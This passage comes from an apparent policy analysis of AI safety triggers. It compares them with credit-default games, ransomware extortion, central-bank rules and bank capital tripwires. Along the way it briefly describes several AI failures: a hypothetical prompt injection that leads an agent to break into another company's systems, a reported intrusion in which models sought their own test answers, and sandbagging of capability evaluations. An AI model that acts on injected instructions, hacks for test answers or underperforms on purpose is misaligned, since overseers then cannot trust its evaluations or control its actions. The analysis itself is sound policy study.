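The court refused to block the deal in January 2018. It found that money could compensate Solus for any loss, and that the industry could rewrite its own contracts if such deals spread. In April, staff at the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that arranged defaults might be market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1 but made it later that month as GSO and Solus settled, before the missed payment counted as a default under the swaps. Hovnanian, which had agreed to default, was the clearest winner. GSO did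 not get the payout it had planned, while Hovnanian paid nothing toward the settlement and kept its cheap financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018).

ISDA, the trade body that writes the standard contracts, then changed the definition. Under its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), a missed payment no longer counts if it neither results from a decline in the company's finances nor causes one. The guidance lists signs of an arranged default, including a deal meant to benefit one side of a swap, new debt likely to trade at a low price, enough cash to pay, and missed payments owed only to an affiliate. Hovnanian's plan had all of these. The change took effect on January 27, 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020).

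The new definition is harder to game but less predictable. ISDA's former chief executive had testified for Solus that traders needed a bright-line rule, and that banning engineered defaults would mean inquiring into a company's intent. ISDA avoided a pure test of intent by asking about the company's finances, but a committee of banks and investors still has to weigh the evidence, and it has no duty to investigate beyond the information it already has. ISDA accepts that the new test may exclude some missed payments that nobody arranged.

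### Could someone provoke an AI incident?

Unlike swaps, AI triggers don't pay anyone when they fire. If an outsider caused a critical safety incident in California, the immediate result would be a short report to a state office, and the outsider would gain little from it. The gain would be larger if the incident led the developer to pause training or delay a release. A competitor would then have more time to catch up, and an investor who had bet against the developer's shares could profit.

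Suppose a developer's competitor hid instructions on a website, and the developer's AI agent read them and broke into another company's systems. Whether this should set off a trigger depends on what the rule is meant to measure. For a capability threshold, the break-in would prove that the agent could do it, whoever gave the instructions. The break-in would be poor evidence of how often the agent misbehaves unprompted, though it would still reveal a weakness that others could exploit.

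Copying ISDA's solution of excluding arranged events is therefore risky. Hovnanian's staged default revealed almost nothing about its finances, so traders lost little by ignoring it. But an AI incident staged by an enemy can still reveal a real danger, and a developer could use the exclusion to blame outsiders for its own failures. A rule could keep the information by requiring a report whether or not the incident was staged, and letting the developer describe any provocation in it.

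### A hacker reports its own victim

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, reportedly broke into MeridianLink, a software company, and demanded money to keep the stolen data private. It then filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accusing MeridianLink of failing to disclose the break-in.

The complaint was wrong about the law. In July, the SEC (2023) had adopted a rule that required companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it was material, meaning important to investors. The complaint, which Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023) reproduces, mentioned the four-day deadline but omitted that it ran from this determination. A company still assessing the damage would not have been late. The duty also didn't begin until December 18, so MeridianLink could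 not have violated it in November.

ALPHV had little prospect of a whistleblower's reward for its SEC complaint, because claimants must identify themselves. Debevoise explains the complaint as a way to pressure the victim into paying. Fewer victims were paying ransoms, and the prospect of an investigation gave them another reason to pay. *Ransomware Attacker Files SEC Complaint to Increase Pressure on Victim* quotes the group's public post, which announced the complaint and gave MeridianLink 24 hours before the group would publish the data. A complaint could put pressure on a victim even if the regulator eventually dismissed it.

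Attackers would get less leverage from current AI laws than from SEC disclosure rules. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, whereas an SEC disclosure is public. SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly, so the theft of a model's weights is not reportable unless someone is hurt. A thief could instead allege that the developer's security fell short of its published safety framework.

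Broader reporting duties would catch more real incidents but also give extortionists more to threaten with. Rules that start the reporting period early involve the same tradeoff. If an AI law copied the US crash-reporting order, under which an allegation is enough, a false, hostile complaint could start the period. New York's reasonable-belief standard is harder to abuse because a bare accusation would not meet it.

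But a complaint made with a hostile motive can still be true. An attacker may be the first to know of a break-in and the only one willing to report it. Outsiders can also complain for better reasons, as the Midas Project did in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. In either case, a regulator has to judge the evidence separately from whoever sent it.

### Leaked test questions

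An outsider could also affect the measurement by publishing a test's questions and answers, which may then end up in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the pass mark is 50, and a model can solve 35% of such tasks without having seen the answers. If it has memorized the answers to 30 of them, it will solve those and about 24 or 25 of the other 70. Its score of about 54 or 55 fires the trigger even though the model lacks the ability being tested.

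A leak can also help a developer avoid a trigger. If a model scores 68 and nobody knows how many answers it had memorized, it could be a model that solves 55% of tasks unaided and had seen 30 answers, or one that solves 35% and had seen about half of them. Only the first would be over the pass mark unaided. OpenAI's framework lets its staff consider how sound a test's methods are when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a suspected leak would be a legitimate reason to discount a high score.

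A competitor that leaked a test could cause a false trigger or give its rival an excuse to dismiss the result, and it couldn't be sure which. Leaking is therefore an unreliable way to harm one company, although it could make the test useless for every company.

The Hugging Face intrusion, in which models sought the answers to their own test, involved no hostile outsider. If nobody had noticed, stolen answers could have raised the models' scores, but the break-in itself showed more hacking ability than memorized answers could.

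### When a rival proceeds without safeguards

A competitor can also weaken a company's response without interfering with its tests, because some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if others don't have comparable ones. The reasoning is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere.

Anthropic's clause changed twice. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly toward global catastrophe. The second version required much less. In February 2026, version 3.0 reversed the starting point, so Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

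| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frees the company | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Nothing needed; the strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Proof | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | A forecast could be enough | None needed |
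| Minimum | Safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully | None stated in the clause | Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections |
| Openness | Public acknowledgment | Press the US government for regulation | Risk Report; the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if it relies on comparisons with rivals |

Suppose safeguards are rated on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Three companies each have safeguards rated 8, and a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 3. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 3. None could go lower by citing the other two, because their safeguards would still be above 3. But if a fifth developer then released a model with safeguards rated 1, the minimum would fall again, because the least careful developer would set it for everyone.

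OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, is weaker when several companies apply it separately. If each of the three added 4% to the overall risk because it considered that too little to matter, together they would add 12%.

OpenAI's framework also allows for competitors in a second place. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions on relaxing safeguards, including the public acknowledgment, appear only in the competitor clause. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary approval without OpenAI formally relaxing anything. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so both passages may change.)

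Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a different weakness, which is that every developer may wait for the others to adopt stronger safeguards first. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable. One company could then lead others to improve their safeguards, but the promise has no effect until a competitor adopts more effective ones.

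A careless developer has little reason to use these clauses deliberately, since it benefits when its rivals' safeguards slow them down. The company that wants to be released is more likely to abuse them. It has a reason to overestimate a rival's model, or to assume the worst about safeguards it can't see. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy was especially open to this because it accepted a prediction about a competitor.

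Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Distrust of rivals adds to the pressure. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Next Web, one Google DeepMind employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone believed xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

### Do large developers want rules that burden smaller ones?

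A company can also gain from a trigger by persuading lawmakers to set it so that competitors bear heavier compliance costs. OpenAI faced this charge in August 2026, when it asked California to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warning that the extra costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it opposed extra state rules in a letter to Governor Newsom, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

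How far that is true depends on the kind of cost. If monitoring takes 20% more computing power, as OpenAI reported for its own, the added cost is the same proportion of every training run, large or small. Staff, policies and review committees cost much the same whatever the size of the run. A hypothetical $20 million for these would be 2% of a $1 billion training budget but 20% of a $100 million one.

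Most startups would escape both, however, if the amended law kept its present compute and revenue thresholds. According to the California State Assembly, a committee added the revenue test specifically to spare smaller startups. After lawmakers raised the figure, the test exempted all but the largest companies, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

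In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz answered the same charge more bluntly. He was discussing an earlier California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train, and he argued that a company spending that much on compute could not plausibly call itself the little guy. His argument is weaker for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which can exceed the compute threshold while still paying its staff from investors' money.

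The charge is more convincing if the competitors are large. OpenAI had already begun paying for stronger monitoring and security after the Hugging Face intrusion, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that required the same of Google, Meta or xAI would add little to OpenAI's costs but could add a lot to theirs. This would give OpenAI a competitive reason to support it even if every startup were exempt.

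A company that slows down alone falls behind, so OpenAI would have the same reason to ask for the rule even if its concern about safety were sincere. Its request therefore doesn't show which motive mattered more, and Kimura himself thought OpenAI could have had both. The timing doesn't show it either, because the intrusion both showed OpenAI the danger and led it to take on the costs.

Other critics focused on OpenAI's record. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode called OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers still didn't realize that a model could be dangerous before its release. Eighteen days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's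 chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks, and Hugging Face had no comparable compliance advantage to protect.

A company's interest is easier to see when it proposes an exemption it already qualifies for. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said it had signed the code. The proposal could have reduced duplicate paperwork, as OpenAI argued, but it would also have let OpenAI satisfy California's rules through a commitment it had already made.

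In September 2026 the company went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI's requests included prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. Such rules would bind OpenAI as well as its competitors. But whoever designed the tests would decide their difficulty, and the largest developers have the most expertise to offer.

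Governments can change or remove a threshold more directly than any company can. The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own, The Next Web reports. If it succeeded in overriding the California, New York and Illinois laws, three of the four statutory compute thresholds would disappear. In Europe, an official who wanted to favor European companies could grant them exceptions generously and use the power to designate smaller models mainly against foreign developers. This favoritism would be harder to detect than a preference written into the threshold itself.

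## What does the debate over rules and discretion say about AI triggers?

European officials can exempt a large model from the EU's duties or impose them on a smaller one, but officials in California, New York and Illinois can do neither. Economists have argued for decades over how much discretion officials should have, mostly with central banks in mind. Their best-known argument for binding officials in advance applies even to officials who are competent and well-meaning.

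### Why choosing later can turn out worse

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the argument with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there. But once houses exist, building dams is better than letting the houses flood. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government could commit to never protecting the houses, rational people would live elsewhere.

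Economists call this time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is best to announce in advance but not best to carry out when the moment comes. In symbols, let S be society's welfare, m the money spent on dams, and h the number of houses, which depends on how much people expect the government to spend. A government that decides in advance should choose m so that

∂S/∂m + (∂S/∂h) × (dh/dm) = 0

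The second term is the effect of the spending policy on how many people build. By the time a flood threatens, the houses are already built, so a government that decides then considers only the first term. Its decision will match one made in advance only if people ignored the policy when they built, or if the number of houses doesn't matter.

Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. This is why few people want governments to decide on patent protection after seeing each invention.

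### The inflation case

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

u = u* − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and λ is a positive number. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, because people have already built the inflation they expect into wages and prices.

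Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, express the policymaker's problem as a cost to keep as low as possible:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. A policymaker who takes expectations as given will raise inflation until one more point does as much harm as good, which happens at π = b/a. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 4, inflation is 4%.

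| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker promises zero and keeps the promise | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The policymaker promises zero, then breaks the promise | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| The policymaker is free to choose, and everyone knows it | 4% | 4% | 8 |

The second row has the best result, but it can't last because people learn to expect 4% inflation. The economy then ends up in the third row, with higher inflation and no fall in unemployment. A policymaker who could not deviate from zero inflation would do better.

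Concern for reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, a policymaker who breaks a promise faces high expectations in the next period. In the example, breaking it gains 8 now and costs 8 later. If the policymaker values the next period at 90% of the present one, the later cost is worth only 7.2, so nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation. The lowest believable promise is

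π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

where q is the value placed on the next period. For q = 0.9 this is about 0.2%, which is close to the ideal. A policymaker who cared half as much about the next period as about this one could credibly promise only 1.3%.

### A regulator that is expected to give way

An AI regulator can face the same problem. Suppose it announces that it will withdraw any model that passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards. Developers believe this and prepare, which benefits the public by 30 invented units per developer. One developer in five still crosses the threshold unprepared. If the regulator withdraws that developer's model, the public loses 10 units because customers lose a useful product, and the harm prevented is worth only 4.

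A regulator that considers only this case will waive the penalty, since enforcing it would lose 6. Developers foresee the waiver, so they don't prepare, and the 30 is lost. If the regulator had bound itself to enforce, it would have lost 6 in one case out of five, an average of 1.2 per developer (0.2 × 6), and kept the 30.

A large developer can also make a waiver more likely. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a regulator that tells banks to take "due care" and decides later how much capital that means. If there is only one bank and adding capital later is expensive, the bank starts with too little, because it knows that a strict requirement would then no longer be worth its cost. This fails when there are many small banks, because no single bank can influence the requirement. Frontier AI has few developers,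 and rebuilding a finished model or its security is expensive, so it is closer to the case of one bank.

Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position would do better to fix the requirement in advance. But they assume that regulators always enforce fixed requirements. The regulator in the AI example also had a fixed requirement, and it still needed something to stop it from waiving the penalty. Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone would notice a departure from them, and a two-year delay before any change took effect, except in emergencies.

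### What a fixed rule can't foresee

The main argument for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for circumstances they haven't imagined. In the example, binding the regulator is worthwhile as long as the average loss from enforcing stays below 150, since one-fifth of 150 is 30. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, hospitals depend on the model and withdrawing it would cause a loss of 20,000. That alone raises the average loss above 200, so a rule without exceptions becomes worse than no rule.

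Economists have found similar limits in monetary policy. Orphanides (1999) used assumptions closer to the models central banks work with and found that if discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is best only under certain conditions.

A rule can also fail because it changes the behavior it was based on. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adjust their decisions when policy changes, so relationships estimated under an old policy are a poor guide to the effects of a new one. This argument is known as the Lucas critique, and Goodhart's law states much the same idea more loosely. According to the Nobel Prize (2004) background paper on Kydland and Prescott's work, the critique's rapid acceptance created a need for models that included people's beliefs about how governments set policy.

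Kydland and Prescott simulated what happens when a government ignores the critique. Their government estimated how firms invest, set the tax credit that looked best, saw firms change their behavior, and estimated again. Under one set of assumptions, the economy became steadier for two rounds, then deteriorated and ended up clearly worse than if the government had never varied the credit. Under another set, the economy's swings grew with every round.

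The critique is therefore an argument against frequent adjustment as well as fixed thresholds. Lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 operations by looking at models whose developers had no threshold to avoid. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year, the developers it looks at will already have adapted to them. If it recommends a lower threshold because some capable models fall just below the current one, and the Legislature agrees, other developers may adapt to the new one. Lucas recommended predicting how people would behave under each possible rule and choosing the rule that would work best, and Kydland and Prescott adopted this approach.

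### When is a detailed rule worth writing?

Legal scholars distinguish a rule, which fixes the details in advance, from a standard such as "take reasonable care", which a regulator or court fills in after the event. Kaplow (1992) compares their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone subject to it has to predict what it will require and a judge or official has to decide afterward. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

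Whether a detailed rule is worth writing therefore depends on how many cases it will cover. Suppose a detailed rule for testing models takes $20 million of research to write and saves $1 million each time it replaces a separate judgment. It pays for itself after 20 models. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will pass 20 in 2027. At these invented costs, a detailed rule would be premature now but worthwhile within about a year. If testing methods changed so fast that the rule had to be rewritten every year, it would have to cover 20 new models a year to justify the expense.

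### Escape clauses and constrained discretion

A rule can allow exceptions without becoming worthless if officials lose something by using them. In an arrangement Susanne Lohmann analyzed in 1992, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts some political damage. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the damage, so the banker's promises are believable. In an extreme crisis dismissal would be worth it, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being dismissed.

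In the AI example, suppose the regulator loses 20 by granting a waiver, perhaps because it must defend its decision at a public hearing. It will enforce in the ordinary case, where it loses only 6 by enforcing, and grant a waiver when hospitals depend on the model. The expected loss per developer is still about 1.2, and most of the deterrence remains. If the regulator lost only 5 by granting a waiver, it would grant one in ordinary cases too and lose the 30. The loss from granting a waiver therefore has to be larger than the loss from enforcing in an ordinary case and smaller than the loss from enforcing in a real emergency.

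Developers can exploit this arrangement the way people exploited the government's willingness to build dams. If regulators grant waivers when hospitals depend on a model, a developer has a reason to sell to hospitals early. The developer would then have helped create a real emergency.

Lohmann (2003) adds in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government in the 1992 model never dismisses the banker, because the banker gives way first. A record without overrides is therefore weak evidence that a rule is binding. An AI regulator that feared its legislature might quietly interpret a threshold leniently, and its files would show no waiver.

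Lohmann also asks who punishes broken promises. Voters can remove a government but notice only simple, visible breaches. Specialists can tell a justified exception from an excuse, though there are usually too few of them to punish anyone. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply target but kept its reputation because it explained each miss to experts who understood the reasons.

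Experts watch for breaches of AI rules, but they have little connection to the wider public. The Midas Project noticed a possible mismatch between OpenAI's framework and its conduct in February 2026, but it could only complain. Few voters or customers would follow an argument about which column of a table contains a condition. A breach that anyone could recognize, such as releasing a model before a required report, would be easier to punish.

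The economists Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin described another compromise, "constrained discretion". A central bank publicly commits to a goal for inflation, chooses how to reach it, and explains itself if it fails. For AI, a law could set the required result, for example that an ordinary user must not be able to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and leave the methods to the developer. Success would be harder to measure than it is for inflation. Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank soon has to explain a miss, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer's safeguards were good enough.

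When the benefit of surprise inflation varies from year to year, Barro and Gordon's ideal rule allows high inflation in emergencies such as wars but requires inflation below the expected rate in calm years. Prices may fall and unemployment may rise in the calm years, but this restraint keeps expectations low enough for surprise inflation to work when it matters most. An AI regulator might likewise have to enforce a trigger in some cases where doing so seems wasteful, so that developers don't treat an occasional waiver as normal.

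### How far does the comparison with central banks hold?

The closest parallel to a central bank is a company that writes its own safety framework, since both bind themselves and can later regret it. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause when keeping it became very burdensome, which fits the theory. But a central bank suffers at once if the public stops believing it, because wages and prices go up. An AI company's customers may not react at all when its safety promise becomes less believable. The expectations of the company's own staff may matter most, because they prepare safeguards in the belief that the company will need them.

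A statute differs more from the monetary models, because it binds someone other than the rule-maker. The regulator has to keep its promise to enforce, as in those models, but the developer also produces the signal that determines when the regulator should act. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public can only form expectations about inflation and can't alter the figure the central bank sees.

Reputation is also likely to be a weaker restraint in AI. It works in the monetary model because the policymaker faces the same choice again soon. If serious triggers fired only once in five years, and a year's delay reduced the value of a future benefit by 10%, q would fall from 0.9 to about 0.59. The lowest believable inflation promise in the example would rise from 0.2% to about 1%. Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism fails altogether if everyone knows when the game will end. A company that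 expected its next model to settle the competition would have little reason to protect its reputation.

The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested would be hard to accept in AI. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models grows fourfold each year, or sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold could be badly out of date before lawmakers could change it.

The choice between rules and discretion is harder still when mistakes are irreversible. A central bank that allows too much inflation can usually bring it down later, with some economic harm, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights have spread. This is a reason to let officials act against a model below the threshold if they find unexpected danger. The time-inconsistency argument mainly concerns their power to excuse a model above the threshold. A law can therefore give officials wide power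 to add duties but little power to waive them.

The power to add duties can also discourage investment. Kydland and Prescott suspected that firms in the 1970s were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Similarly, a developer might not build a useful small model if it feared an unpredictable designation. Publishing the grounds for designation would reduce that fear, but it would also show developers what to avoid.

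### When the tested party can fake the result

The theory of falsifiable tests covers faked inputs, which the monetary models leave out. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator who wants to approve only products that meet a standard and a manufacturer who wants approval regardless. The manufacturer can fake the test's input, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The paper's examples include the software that carmakers used to pass emissions tests.

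Suppose safeguards are meant for models that can solve more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer can make its model score below its true ability, but for each percentage point it hides, it loses the equivalent of 5% of what it would gain by escaping the safeguards. It will hide up to 20 points, so if the trigger is a score of 50%, models that can actually solve up to 70% of the tasks will escape.

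The regulator can correct for this by lowering the trigger to 30%. Hiding the necessary 20 points is then just worthwhile for the developer of a 50% model, but not for the developer of a 51% model. Developers of models between 30% and 50% still fake their results to stay under the trigger, but the safeguards weren't meant for those models. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test in their theoretical model has to induce this kind of faking for products that deserve approval. In practice, the lower trigger would be unfair to scrupulous developers, because one that refused to cheat on a 40% model would have to install safeguards the model didn't need.

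A stricter trigger is no longer enough if faking has little downside. If hiding each point of ability reduced the gain from escaping the trigger by only 1%, it would be worthwhile to hide all the ability of even a model at 80%, and no trigger would catch it. The best test then gives some dangerous models a chance of escaping the trigger without faking, which reduces the incentive to fake. If faking has no downside, the test reveals nothing, wherever the trigger is set. Ways of detecting faking help most when its downside is small, and they are the only way to make a test informative when it has none.

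Capability evaluations may be among the easiest triggers to game. In the UK exercise, the auditors did no better than chance at identifying models trained to underperform. Better detection would probably help more than a lower threshold. Compute triggers are harder to game in some ways than in others. By Rahman's estimates, hiding a run of 10^25 operations costs about $20 million, which is a real deterrent, but a developer that leaves a teacher model's compute out of its student's count under the Commission's guidelines doesn't need to hide anything.

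Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that once a regulator has committed to a test, it gains nothing by also committing to how it will respond to the result. This follows from their assumption that rejecting a bad product has no downside for the regulator, which is why the finding only seems to contradict Kydland and Prescott. In the AI example, the harm from enforcement outweighed the benefit, so a regulator with an excellent test could still fail to act on the result.

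### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the debate to frontier AI. It contrasts broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be "safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a set protocol. Rules are clearer and more certain than principles, and easier and less expensive to enforce, but they adapt less well as circumstances change and they encourage box-ticking.

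Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They think requirements should probably become more specific over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives. It also assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

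The three state laws partly follow this pattern. They use a precise rule to decide which developers are covered, then let large developers write their own capability thresholds and safeguards. The oversight is much weaker than Schuett and colleagues wanted. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and that audit won't cover the company's choice of thresholds. If no one can challenge how a company interprets a broad principle, the principle gives discretion to the company rather than the regulator.

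Starting with principles also creates a time-inconsistency problem. Legislators may sincerely intend to replace the principles with strict rules in a few years, but by then developers will have built their products and security around a loose interpretation, and changing them will be expensive. As with Kotowski and colleagues' single bank, strict rules may no longer seem worth the cost, and developers who foresee this have less reason to prepare. Legislators could make the plan more believable by writing a date for the stricter rules into the first law, but they would then have to commit before knowing which practices work.

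## How have automatic triggers worked in banking and financial markets?

American bank supervisors in the 1980s had wide discretion over weak banks, and they often behaved as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. Supervisors had preferred to work informally with the banks' managers, but GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half of the cases this neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. In testimony the same year, GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72, and it called for a "tripwire system".

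### Prompt corrective action

Congress created such a system in 1991, under the name prompt corrective action. The signal is a bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures them. Supervisors must sort banks into five categories and take harsher steps as a bank moves down. These were the levels during the 2008 crisis, as GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives them:

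| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

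Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by their risk, and the leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets. One bad ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital, and supervisors must generally close a critically undercapitalized one within 90 days. (Regulators raised some of the levels in 2013.)

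The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks set off the trigger by falling into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 caused losses to the insurance fund, although the rule's main purpose was to prevent such losses. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those from the 25 banks that failed without ever setting off the trigger. Of the 299 banks that did not fail, only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

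GAO's main explanation is that capital ratios respond late to a bank's problems. Its loans, earnings or management usually go wrong first, and its capital ratio falls only when it records the losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $80 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 8%. If borrowers will never repay $50 million of its loans but the bank hasn't yet recorded the loss, it still reports 8% and counts as well capitalized on that measure. Once it records the loss, its ratio drops to 3.2% ($30 million over $950 million) and it becomes undercapitalized. Managers have some say in when to record a loss, so a weak bank can postpone the trigger.

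Nearly half of the failures came after the bank had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Yet more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases supervisors still took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or set off the trigger. They could downgrade a bank for unsafe practices and enforce standards unrelated to capital, but GAO had earlier found that they made little use of those standards.

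Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the trigger properly when it fired, so failure to follow the rule doesn't explain the losses. Before it fired, they had discretion and often waited to act, much as supervisors had in the 1980s.

GAO's figures don't measure how many failures the rule prevented. The 569 banks don't include those that raised capital to stay out of the lower categories, and regulators told GAO that the rule does encourage banks to raise capital. They also said the rule wasn't designed for so steep a decline. That explanation is fair, but a rule meant to protect the insurance fund matters most when many banks are failing at once.

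GAO then tested other signals and found that measures of loan quality and of liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) helped predict failure a year or two ahead. These measures were also better at identifying the banks that had failed without setting off the trigger. Of 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the rule, and raising the capital levels was among their favorite options. Higher levels would make the trigger fire sooner, but a bank that hadn't recorded its losses could still pass. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger based on loan quality or liquidity, which would give a separate warning.

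### Contingent capital and the share price

Contingent capital is a bond that absorbs a bank's losses automatically. If the bank's capital falls below a set level, the bond converts into shares or the bank writes it off, which reduces the bank's debt without public money. A trigger based on the capital ratio has the delay that GAO described, so some economists proposed using the bank's share price, which reflects bad news as soon as investors hear it.

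*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) showed that a share price is an unreliable trigger because it depends partly on whether investors expect the trigger to fire. For example, a hypothetical bank has 100 shares and owes $100 on a bond that converts into 50 new shares if the share price falls to $5 or less. The bank is worth $700 after subtracting its other debts.

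If investors expect no conversion, the shareholders own $700 minus the $100 owed on the bond, or $6 a share, so the trigger doesn't fire. If investors expect conversion, the $700 is split among 150 shares, or $4.67 a share, so the trigger fires. Either expectation proves correct if enough investors hold it, and the bank's business doesn't determine which one they hold.

The bondholder has a reason to manipulate the share price, because it gets $100 without conversion but 50 shares worth $233 if it sells the bank's shares until the price reaches $5. Someone trying to push down a share price ordinarily has to overcome buyers who know the shares are worth more. Here, the shares are worth only the lower price once investors expect conversion, so buyers have no reason to bid it back up.

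A bond that the bank writes off has the opposite problem. Suppose the bank is worth $550. With the bond in place, a share is worth $4.50, which is low enough that the trigger should fire. But writing off the bond raises the share's value to $5.50, at which the trigger should not have fired, so no share price is consistent with the rule.

Both problems disappear if the bond converts into 20 shares, because at $5 each these are worth exactly the $100 owed and neither side gains. Sundaresan and Wang proved that a market trigger gives a single, predictable price only if investors expect no gain or loss at conversion. But shareholders then lose nothing when the trigger fires, so the bond can't discourage managers from taking too much risk.

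### Credit Suisse

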